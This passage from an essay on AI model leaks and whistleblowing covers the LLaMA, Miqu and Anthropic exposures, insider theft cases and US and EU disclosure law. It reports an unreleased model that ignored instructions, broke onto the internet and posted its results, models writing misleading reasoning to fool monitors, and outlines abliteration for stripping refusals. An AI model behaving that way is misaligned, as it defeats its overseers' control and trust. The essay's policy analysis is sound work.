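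There is little evidence that the leak caused harm. In June 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta about it and warned of fraud, malicious software and harassment, but they mostly described what might happen. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted a Llama model with 13 billion weights for military use. Meta had openly released a newer model of that size in July 2023, so the researchers may not have needed the leaked one.

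The second leak came in January 2024, when an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu, with 70 billion weights, on Hugging Face. In some users' tests, it scored not far behind GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. He said the leaked copy had a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a company trace a copy's source.

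Mistral could trace the leak but not undo it. Mensch responded with good humour, suggesting on the model's page that the uploader consider crediting the company. Hobbyists could run Miqu on a home computer with two powerful graphics cards, and made popular versions for writing fiction. Businesses had good reason to avoid it because Mistral had not licensed it. No well-known case of serious misuse involves Miqu.

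Mensch's phrase suggests that the employee was excited about the model and did not object to Mistral's secrecy, but it is only the company's description. Even if the employee had acted on principle, the leak would have exposed very little, because Mistral was already offering the model to customers.

### Why a leak is permanent but still costly to use

Unlike the flaw that EternalBlue exploited, leaked weights cannot be patched, and every recipient can make perfect copies. A court can order a website to delete the files, but it cannot order people it cannot identify to do so. On a file-sharing network, the files sit on users' machines, so there is no central store to clear. Recipients also train altered versions and share them, so the company soon has many models to look for.

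The commercial value of leaked weights falls with time. Mistral already considered Miqu old when it leaked, and Meta published better models than LLaMA within five months. The danger to the public may fall more slowly. A model that can help a criminal write malicious software will still be dangerous in three years, when it is far behind the best models, unless defences have improved.

Running a large model is expensive mainly because of memory. To answer at a useful speed, a computer has to hold the weights in the fast memory of specialised chips. The memory needed is at least

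*W* × *b*

where *W* is the number of weights and *b* is the number of bytes used to store each one. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each needs as much of this memory as it does disk space, 2,000 gigabytes. The Nvidia H100, a common chip in AI data centres, has 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone would fill 25 of them. At roughly $30,000 each, the chips would cost $750,000 before anyone paid for servers and electricity. Storing each weight in half a byte reduces the number of chips to seven, usually with some loss of accuracy. The smallest LLaMA model needs only about 3.5 gigabytes at that setting, which is why it fitted on a laptop.

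Serving a model to many customers takes far more chips than running a single copy. In March 2026, draft announcements that leaked from Anthropic described its new model, Claude Mythos, as "very expensive for us to serve", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). But someone who wants only one copy can rent the hardware. If each chip cost $3 an hour, 25 would cost $75 an hour. The expense would keep a leaked frontier model off most home computers, but it would not stop a government or a well-funded criminal group. Companies that rent out chips could check who their customers are, which is one of the few controls left after a leak.

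### Three exposures at Anthropic

The Mythos drafts were the first of three exposures at Anthropic within about a month. Outsiders obtained something different each time. In the third case they gained *access* to a model, meaning they could use it while its weights stayed on servers they did not control. Access falls between learning about a model and possessing it.

| Exposure in 2026 | What outsiders obtained | Kind |
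|---|---|---|
| Drafts about Claude Mythos, March | News of the model, its claimed abilities and the release plan | Conduct |
| Source code of Claude Code, March | The software around a model, without any weights | Limited capability, with some conduct |
| Use of Mythos Preview, April | Answers from the model | Access |

The drafts became public because a wrong setting in Anthropic's content management system left nearly 3,000 internal documents open to anyone. The drafts described a model larger and more intelligent than any the company had released, and "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Anthropic planned to release it slowly, starting with a small group of customers who would evaluate its uses in cybersecurity. The company then confirmed to *Fortune* that it was testing the model and considered it a "step change".

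Readers of Anthropic's drafts learned that the model existed and that the company thought it dangerous, but they could not run it or build one. Rivals learned that a larger model had apparently performed much better, which is an idea hazard in Bostrom's sense. An employee who told a reporter about a withheld model would reveal much the same things. The loss to Anthropic was small, since it had written the drafts for possible publication and announced the model itself in April.

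At the end of March, a packaging error put the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, into a public release. The assistant runs on a customer's computer and sends requests to a Claude model on Anthropic's servers. The more than 500,000 lines of code showed how the assistant gets the model to plan a task, edit files and check the results. A rival could copy those methods for its own assistant but would still need a model. Anthropic blamed human error and had copies removed from GitHub, but by then programmers were rewriting the code in other languages.

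The code also gave readers some evidence of Anthropic's conduct. It reportedly included an "undercover" mode for Anthropic employees working on public software projects, with instructions for the assistant not to reveal internal information or that an AI had helped. People who work on those projects may well want to know about this. An employee who objected to the practice could have quoted the few relevant lines without releasing the other half a million lines of code.

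The third exposure concerned the model itself. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) recounts a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private online chat had started using Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them was an Anthropic contractor. The company had restricted the model to about 40 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so they could strengthen their security before any wider release. Anthropic told Bloomberg it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through one of its suppliers. Despite the word "leaked" in the title, the article describes people using the model and does not mention anyone obtaining its weights.

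That difference affects what Anthropic could do next. A company can close an account, and it may have records of what the intruders asked the model to do. After a leak of weights, it can't cut off access and has no records of how the model is used. But access is dangerous for as long as it lasts, and the group could still use the model when Bloomberg published its report. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, said it had used a preview of Mythos to find and fix 271 security flaws. An intruder who found flaws like these would still know about them after losing access. Bloomberg reported that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks.

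David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told *Fortune* that if an online chat group could get in, China already had. He was guessing, and the group had an advantage because one of its members was a contractor. Still, the flaws Mozilla found are a reason not to take much comfort from the mild results of the LLaMA and Miqu leaks, since neither model could have found serious flaws on that scale in a well-tested browser.

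### Linwei Ding and Abdulrahman Alfozan

Apparently no one inside Anthropic was trying to inform the public in any of the company's three exposures. In two criminal cases, American prosecutors accused insiders of deliberately taking or recording secrets, but they did not describe a principled motive in either case.

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. According to the 2025 indictment, there were more than 1,000 files. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* explains that they described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. While still employed at Google, Ding founded a company in China that proposed to develop systems for training large models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes one of the company's documents, which mentioned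 experience with Google's platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Trade secrets are commercially valuable information that the owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The espionage counts also required proof that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Judge Vince Chhabria found too little evidence of this for the period when Ding was copying the files, and overturned the espionage convictions on 20 August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

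Ding's seven theft convictions stand. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort". Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Ding took no model weights, but his files described how Google got thousands of chips to work together, which a company must do to train a large model. Ding did not offer the files to the public, who would have learned nothing from them about any wrongdoing by Google.

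On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a hidden audio recorder in a conference room that executives used. Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty, and the charge remains unproven. Prosecutors did not accuse the Saudi government of directing him, according to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*. The Free Press Journal's *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan?* reports that OpenAI has no indication that he improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data.

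The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* reports that in October prosecutors suggested Alfozan wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government or both. Neither motive would make him a principled insider. Prosecutors also described messages in which a member of the Saudi royal family urged him to join an AI project in Saudi Arabia. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports that, according to prosecutors, Alfozan was willing but wanted to stay until his OpenAI shares vested.

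Prosecutors later narrowed their claims. In November they told the court they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign government. At a hearing on 24 November, they said they had recovered 540 recordings, dozens of them allegedly of OpenAI meetings, and had found trade-secret material on his computer. These statements don't necessarily conflict, because an engineer may have such material for his job. Judge Alex Tse said there was "no spy story" at that point and ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*.

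The next day prosecutors asked the court to send him back to custody, arguing that his ties to Saudi Arabia gave him a reason to flee. A hearing on their request was due on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026). The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though Alfozan's lawyers plan to seek a delay.

### Why training methods are hard to contain

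Unlike a trillion weights, a researcher's explanation of which training method worked can be recorded by a microphone in a conference room. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), calls this kind of knowledge an *algorithmic insight*, a term covering new techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems.

According to the study, insights are much harder to contain than weights. A company can keep its weights on a few well-guarded servers and watch for large transfers of data. It cannot do the same with an insight, which may be in code, documents, chat messages and the memories of many employees. Someone can pass it on in a short conversation, perhaps without noticing. The study identifies 44 ways in which insights could leak. Participating experts rated threats involving people, such as informants and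 careless staff, as highly feasible even for the least capable adversaries.

The Indian Express reports that in late October 2026 the security company Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into Anthropic and reached chat channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic mentioned only business contacts and basic account records when it described the data. OpenAI says that the hacker who entered its messaging system in 2023 reached only channels open to the whole company.

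Learning a more efficient training method can save a developer a great deal of hardware. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed for a language model to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. A new method that divides the computing power needed by *k* is therefore equivalent to about 8 × log₂ *k* months of average progress. For example, a method that cuts the requirement to a quarter is equivalent to about 16 months, and a rival that learned it could use 25,000 chips to train a model that would otherwise have needed 100,000.

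That is probably the most the rival could gain. Its engineers would have to make the method work with their own code and data, and they might already have found something similar. Soviet physicists faced the same kind of delay when they repeated the work described in stolen American papers. But a disclosed training method can save a competent recipient so much effort that it counts as a capability disclosure, even though the recipient gets no model.

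A method may be worth more to a large AI company or a government than any one model's weights, because it can help them build a series of better models. Leaked weights can also reveal methods, since someone who studies the weights can work out some of the techniques behind them.

RAND's main remedy is compartmentalisation, or letting each employee see only what their work requires. At the highest levels of protection, RAND envisages isolated buildings, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. It acknowledges that such measures would make research slower and harder. They could also make wrongdoing easier to hide, because fewer employees would know enough to recognise it. A company could reduce that problem by restricting access to its training methods while letting more of its staff see the results of safety tests.

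An employee who talks to a reporter needs to be careful not to reveal technical methods, even if she hands over no documents. Klaus Fuchs gave away more than he had planned because the Soviets asked for details, and reporters ask follow-up questions too. If a reporter asks why the new model is harder to monitor, she might give away a valuable design choice by answering honestly.

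## What the law lets an AI employee disclose

No American statute makes all information about how AI models work secret, as the Atomic Energy Act does for the design of nuclear bombs. AI companies protect their secrets mainly through employment contracts and trade secret law, and they can dismiss or sue an employee who passes those secrets on. Her legal protection depends on what she discloses and to whom. She might report a hidden danger to a regulator, tell a reporter that the company is withholding a model, give an outside evaluator the results of internal tests, or publish the model's weights. Of these, American law clearly protects only the report to the regulator, and only under certain conditions.

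### The OpenAI agreements and the gap in the law

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, put nearly $2 million of his vested shares at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

That June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower laws protected reports of illegal acts but not of risks that no law yet prohibited. They asked companies for an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts. They accepted that nobody should release confidential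 information unnecessarily, and that employees should use the anonymous channel first once their company provided one. Until then, they wanted to remain free to warn the public.

In July 2024, insiders said that OpenAI's agreements appeared to require staff to get permission before taking concerns to regulators. OpenAI denied that it had ever barred such reports, and in October it published its whistleblowing policy. Transformer's late 2025 article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* calls the policy general and short on specific guarantees. It also points out that reports went through OpenAI's legal team, which would have to defend the company against them. Anthropic was about to publish its own policy at the time. Since January 2026, California law has required the largest developers to give safety staff an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and normally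 show the reports to directors every quarter.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested, supported the letter's complaint that many whistleblower laws protect only reports of lawbreaking. A company that releases a model without following its own safety policy may create a serious risk without breaking any law. An employee who reported this could lose her job and have no legal claim. The report suggested that lawmakers consider protecting a broader range of reports, perhaps including good-faith reports of risk.

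### Reporting a hidden danger to a regulator

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, three months later. It applies to *frontier developers*, which have used or intend to use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws.

SB 53 closes part of the gap by turning some company promises into legal duties. A frontier developer with revenue above $500 million a year must publish a safety framework and follow it. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models. An older California law protects any employee who reports a violation of law to a government agency, including a violation of SB 53.

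For dangers that break no law, SB 53 protects only a *covered employee*, meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, finds this definition unclear. It could cover anyone who works on information security, or only a few members of a safety team.

The covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a *catastrophic risk*. That means a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, because a model does one of these things:

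- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The thresholds exclude many serious warnings. The list includes autonomous cyberattacks, but the two OpenAI employees who warned of poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack could have relied on this part of SB 53 only if they had reason to expect a billion dollars of damage or dozens of casualties. LawAI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify. A cyberattack directed by a human would not qualify either, however large, so an employee who fears that criminals will use a model to break into hospitals has less protection than one who fears that the model will escape control.

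She may take her report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her at work, or another covered employee with power to investigate or correct the problem. The company cannot enforce a contract that stops her. If it punishes her and she shows that her report contributed to the decision, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway. A court can order a temporary remedy while the case continues. LawAI doubts that the state's fine for retaliation, at most $10,000, would deter a company of this size, though she can also sue for damages.

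LawAI warns that "federal authority" in SB 53 may not include members of Congress. An employee would need legal advice on whether the law covered her before answering questions from a member such as Greg Casar.

Whether an employee may hand over trade secrets is a separate question from whether she is protected from dismissal. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives her immunity from civil and criminal liability under federal and state trade secret law if she discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She may also include the secret in a court filing under seal. The immunity does not excuse breaking into files.

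A covered employee can report a lawful but catastrophic danger under SB 53, but the federal immunity requires a suspected violation. She would therefore be safer if she could also point to a breach of the company's published framework. The immunity would then let her include even a training method if the official needs it to understand the violation. Lawmakers could allow this because the disclosure must stay confidential. SB 53 similarly exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law and requires officials to weigh trade secrets and security before passing reports on.

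Workers elsewhere depend on state laws, which vary. New York's general whistleblower law covers contractors as well as employees and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the danger is to one person. Sayidali and colleagues write that most other states protect only reports of legal violations.

### The federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give AI workers nationwide broader protection than SB 53 does. Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bipartisan bill in May 2025. It would protect reports of a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, without requiring a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that it would also cover former employees and independent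 contractors. Workers could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers, and could win back their jobs with double back pay, according to Legisletter's bill summary, *S. 1792*.

Congress has not passed the bill. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that contained nearly the same protections. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, which any single senator can block, and it was still pending on 5 November. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next one. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is unclear what form any AI legislation would take.

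Congress could also weaken the state protections. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that a House package would, according to the office of one of its authors, replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. An early draft of the package included whistleblower protections. If the final version overrode SB 53's protections without replacing them, and Grassley's bill failed, AI employees in California would have less protection than they have now.

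### Telling a reporter about a withheld model

California's SB 53 lets a company keep a model's existence secret from the public while the model is used only internally, because a developer must publish a report on a new model only when it makes the model available to others. The largest developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Those summaries are confidential, and reporters cannot get them through public records requests.

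An employee who truthfully tells a reporter about such a model may therefore be revealing something lawful to someone who is not a permitted recipient. LawAI finds that SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when danger is imminent. The federal trade secret immunity does not cover disclosures to reporters, and the recipients described for Grassley's bill do not include them. The disclosure is not necessarily a crime, but the company could dismiss her, sue her for breach of contract and perhaps argue that the model's existence was a trade secret.

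The Axios sources who described models writing misleading reasoning for their monitors may have been able to make a protected report to someone else. Under SB 53, a model deceiving its developer to defeat monitoring can count as a *critical safety incident* if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. A developer has 15 days to report such an incident to the Office of Emergency Services. An employee who reasonably believed that her company had failed to do so could tell the attorney general, but SB 53 would not clearly protect her if she told Axios.

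European law protects some disclosures to the press. The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive covers people, including contractors, who learn of a breach of EU law through their work. They may go public if they have reported to the authorities, with or without reporting internally first, and the authorities have taken no appropriate action within the set time, usually three months and at most six. They may go public immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. They may also do so if reporting to the authorities would expose them to retaliation or is unlikely to work, for instance because someone may destroy the evidence.

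From August 2026, the EU's AI Act applies these rules to violations of the Act itself. An engineer in Paris who had reported a violation and heard nothing for months could then take it to a newspaper, but she would still need a violation to report. Most of the Act's duties for developers begin when a model reaches the European market, and lawyers disagree about how far they extend to a model used only inside a company. If withholding the model is lawful, neither the Directive nor SB 53 covers revealing it. An engineer in San Francisco would also struggle to use European employment protections against an American employer.

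### Giving test results to an outside evaluator

Neither SB 53 nor the federal trade secret immunity covers disclosures to independent evaluators, even though an evaluator may understand a failed safety test much better than a state official does. An employee generally needs her employer's permission to share unpublished results with an evaluator, and she should get it in writing, given OpenAI's dispute with the three researchers it dismissed in October 2026.

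Evaluators have little protection. LawAI says that SB 53 covers neither contractors nor the organisations that test models, although companies rely on both for safety work. Even METR's staff, who have "employee-like access" to Anthropic's systems, are not Anthropic's employees under California law. If one of them reported a danger to the attorney general and Anthropic ended the arrangement, SB 53 would probably not protect that person. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that covering contractors could improve accountability, but companies might have to build extra reporting channels for them.

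Bommasani and colleagues also discuss a *safe harbor* for independent researchers, a promise that they will not face bans or lawsuits for testing models in the public interest. More than 350 researchers and advocates called for one in March 2024. It would help someone who finds a flaw in a model on the market, but would do little for an employee with results from a withheld model, because outsiders cannot test that model and the safe harbor would not cover passing on internal documents.

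If the results show a catastrophic risk or a violation, she can take an indirect route by giving them to the attorney general and suggesting an evaluator who could interpret them. LawAI says the state's agencies need this kind of specialist help. She can also check the company's public claims about outside evaluators. When a large developer releases a model, it must say how far outside evaluators took part in assessing the risks. If it exaggerates their role, any employee can report that as a possible violation.

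### Publishing the weights

None of these laws protects an employee who posts a model's weights on a public server. The people who download them are not permitted recipients under SB 53, and the federal immunity requires the disclosure to be confidential. The EU Directive waives liability only if the employee had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach, and it is hard to imagine a breach that she could reveal only by giving everyone the model.

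Lawmakers have treated the loss of model weights as a danger for insiders to report. Under SB 53, a theft of weights that leads to death or injury is a critical safety incident, and large developers must describe how they protect unreleased weights. Grassley's bill would protect workers who report security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology. An employee who finds the weights badly guarded could use these rules to report the problem, but uploading the weights to prove her point would cause the loss the rules are meant to prevent.

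She could also face prosecution. Federal law makes it a crime to take a trade secret with intent to benefit someone other than its owner economically, knowing that this will injure the owner. Linwei Ding, who copied Google's files while planning his own company, plainly fit that description. Someone who uploaded a secret on principle could argue that she wanted to inform the public, not enrich anyone. Prosecutors could answer that she knew she was giving every competitor an expensive product for free. No court has decided such a case, but the company could sue her for damages without proving that she intended to benefit anyone economically.

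### Whether narrow channels are enough

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), examines how countries could check that their rivals were obeying shared rules, such as a requirement to test powerful models before wide deployment. It describes six methods, including monitoring devices attached to AI chips, interviews with staff and whistleblower programmes. The whistleblower programmes are meant to be "narrowly scoped" and "non-public", and the wider scheme aims to protect models, data and code from theft. An employee could report that her company had skipped the required tests, but she would not be allowed to hand over the model.

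The proposal also addresses Mordechai Vanunu's problem of needing technical details to be believed. If inspectors could check a tip against records from the chips, the employee would need to tell them only where to look. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but are unsure how well they would work, because a small, loyal team might keep a violation secret. Most of the technical checks still need years of development, and the countries concerned have not agreed on any rules to verify.

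Critics of narrow channels can object that an insider may follow every rule and achieve nothing. Much of the evidence comes from LawAI, which notes that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, the attorney general has no clear mandate to act if nobody has broken the law, and no federal agency has established authority over catastrophic AI risks. A covered employee could therefore report a lawful danger and keep her job, but the company could change nothing. Transformer's reporter, who has worked with many whistleblowers, writes that almost all of them tried an official channel before going to the press. If the official channel fails and the law forbids all others, employees have less reason to keep to it the more worried they are.

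The risk to trade secrets justifies limiting what an employee may tell the public, but not barring her from speaking publicly at all. Companies argue that a right to go public would let staff release trade secrets whenever they lost an argument. Their worry is reasonable, because a reporter cannot be required to keep a training method confidential, and an employee may misjudge which details would help a rival.

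The Right to Warn letter and the EU Directive suggest a workable compromise, in which the employee goes to the authorities first and to the public if the authorities fail to act. California could add such a rule to SB 53 and extend it to serious dangers even when no law has been broken. If the attorney general had not acted within three months, a covered employee could tell a reporter that a withheld model existed, which safety tests it had failed and how often. She would remain liable for publishing its weights, code or training methods. Three months is a long time in AI development, so the rule would also need the Directive's exception for emergencies.

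## Which disclosure an AI insider's reasons support

An employee may have a good reason to break her company's secrecy even if the law does not protect her, and that reason affects what she should disclose. If she objects to the secrecy around a withheld model, she may think that the company is misleading the public, that the model is dangerous, that outsiders cannot check the company's claims, or that no single company should hold such power. Only the last of these gives her a serious reason to release the weights.

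### When the company is misleading the public

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had temporarily withdrawn an unreleased model from internal use. The model had ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub. The company apparently waited at least ten weeks to disclose this, as Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* points out. In the meantime OpenAI celebrated the model's success in mathematics without mentioning the misbehaviour.

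During those ten weeks, an employee could have corrected the public's impression by disclosing only what the model had done, when, and which managers knew. Releasing the model's weights would not have revealed these facts.

Leaking the weights would probably have helped the company change the subject. It could truthfully have called itself the victim of a theft, and reporters would have started covering what strangers were doing with the model. An employee who expects the company to deny her claims can show her proof privately to an expert, as Mordechai Vanunu did.

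### When the model is dangerous

An employee who thinks the model is dangerous wants fewer people to be able to misuse it, or the company to stop using it until it is safer. She can pursue either aim by telling a regulator or the public which tests the model failed, but leaking the weights would defeat both. Many of the employees Axios described in November 2026 feared even a release that their company could monitor.

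Anyone who has the weights can also remove the model's trained refusals, for example by *abliteration*, in which a programmer compares the model's internal calculations on harmful and harmless requests, finds the pattern associated with refusing, and edits the weights to suppress it. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make undoing them burdensome.

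An insider might also leak a version that never had safeguards. Transformer notes that researchers often test variants without the safeguards that the company adds before release.

### When outsiders cannot check the company's claims

The weights have some value to outside researchers. With a copy, researchers can train the model further, examine its internal workings and run as many tests as they like without the company's permission. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model whose published weights let independent researchers study the safety of a system close to the best of its day.

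Whether an employee needs to release the weights depends on the claim she wants outsiders to check. If the company says that it tested the model before staff began using it, outsiders need dated records. If it says that its monitors catch most rule-breaking, they need the monitors and the logs as well as the model. They could use the weights alone to test only claims about the model's own behaviour, such as the claim that it cannot help someone make a biological weapon, and supervised access would be enough for those tests.

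A leak could make checking harder. Altered copies would soon circulate, and researchers might not know whether they had the version the company used. A company that has just lost its weights is also likely to give outside testers less access to the next model.

### When one company holds the power alone

An employee who thinks exclusive control of a model is wrong can tell voters, legislators and competition authorities about it, but telling them will not give anyone else the model. Releasing the weights would do so immediately. Theodore Hall said he helped the Soviet Union for a similar reason, to end the American monopoly on the atomic bomb.

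A leak would share that power unevenly. Very large models are expensive to run, so rival companies and governments would gain the most. The original company would keep its researchers, chips and training methods, and could use them to build a better model. The leak would therefore end the company's exclusive control of only one model, and this would make a difference only until others could build an equally good one themselves.

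### The July 2026 dispute over open weights

In the summer of 2026, the AI industry argued publicly about the concentration of power. The Chinese company Moonshot had just introduced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of improper *distillation* (training one model on another's answers).

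On 24 July a group of companies published a letter against such restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 signatories that day, including Nvidia and Palantir. Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that 235 had signed by 2 August, including OpenAI.

The signatories argue that open weights spread the gains from AI, because a university or small business can adapt a good model without training its own or depending on one supplier. They also deny that closed models are safe by default. A closed model can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and if a whole economy relies on a few of them, one failure affects everyone. They say defenders need models as capable as those attackers use.

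Hugging Face's experience supports the argument that open-weight models help defenders. When OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, its staff tried to investigate with leading closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work as a suspected attack. The staff used open-weight models instead, CBS News reports. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help to stop millions. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety organisation, who thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can.

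Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a post the company published. He wrote that Anthropic had never sought a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He agreed that they increase competition and give customers more control, but doubted that wide access always helps defenders more than attackers. His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. He proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to provide evidence for deciding which were too dangerous to release.

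Both sides had money at stake. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warned that safety rules could entrench the largest companies. Many of the signatories sell chips, computing services or products that become more attractive when good models are free. Amodei's proposal is still the better answer to their disagreement about defence, because the balance between attackers and defenders probably varies by capability, and tests can show which capabilities a model has.

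The letter's signatories were defending developers who choose to publish their own models, although an employee could quote much of it to defend a leak. They accept that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and say that unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models are a legitimate concern. A developer planning an open release can remove dangerous material from the training data, test how easily users could strip out the safeguards, and give access in stages. Someone who leaks a withheld model skips whichever of these steps the company has not taken.

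A leak would also worsen the danger that concerns Amodei most, that of an authoritarian government obtaining more powerful AI than the United States has. He wants to keep advanced chips from such governments because training a leading model takes so many chips. A government that obtained the weights of an American model would need only enough chips to run it.

### How long a leak would make a difference

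The effect of a leak depends partly on how soon an equally good open-weight model would have appeared anyway. Researchers estimate this by taking an open model's test score and finding when a closed model first reached it. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) made the latest estimate on 3 December in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, putting Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177.

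Other estimates from 2026 are mostly somewhat longer:

- In May the research organisation Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January on its general index of ability.
- AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July study by Britain's AI Security Institute, put the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.
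- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gave that figure for the best open model in October.
- In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap for Chinese models might grow to nine months as the United States restricted their access to chips and American companies made distillation harder.

A lag measured in days can understate the difference in ability if the best models have just improved sharply. Tom's Hardware gives Kimi K3.1 Pro 47 points on a widely used index, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The estimates also compare open models with closed models already on sale. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* calls it very likely that OpenAI and Anthropic have far better models in-house than their Chinese rivals do, and notes that American companies often take months to release a model.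 If a withheld model is four months ahead of the best models on sale, and open models are three months behind those, a leak would give strangers the technology about seven months early.

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) doubts that withholding a model achieves much when open models are catching up so fast. But if he is right, leaking the model would not achieve much either.

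A lag of a few months can matter a great deal to people who defend computer systems. AISI describes it as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have anything as good. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October experiment with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Researchers gave the model fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users, and it produced working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each.

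### The best case for leaking, and the answers to it

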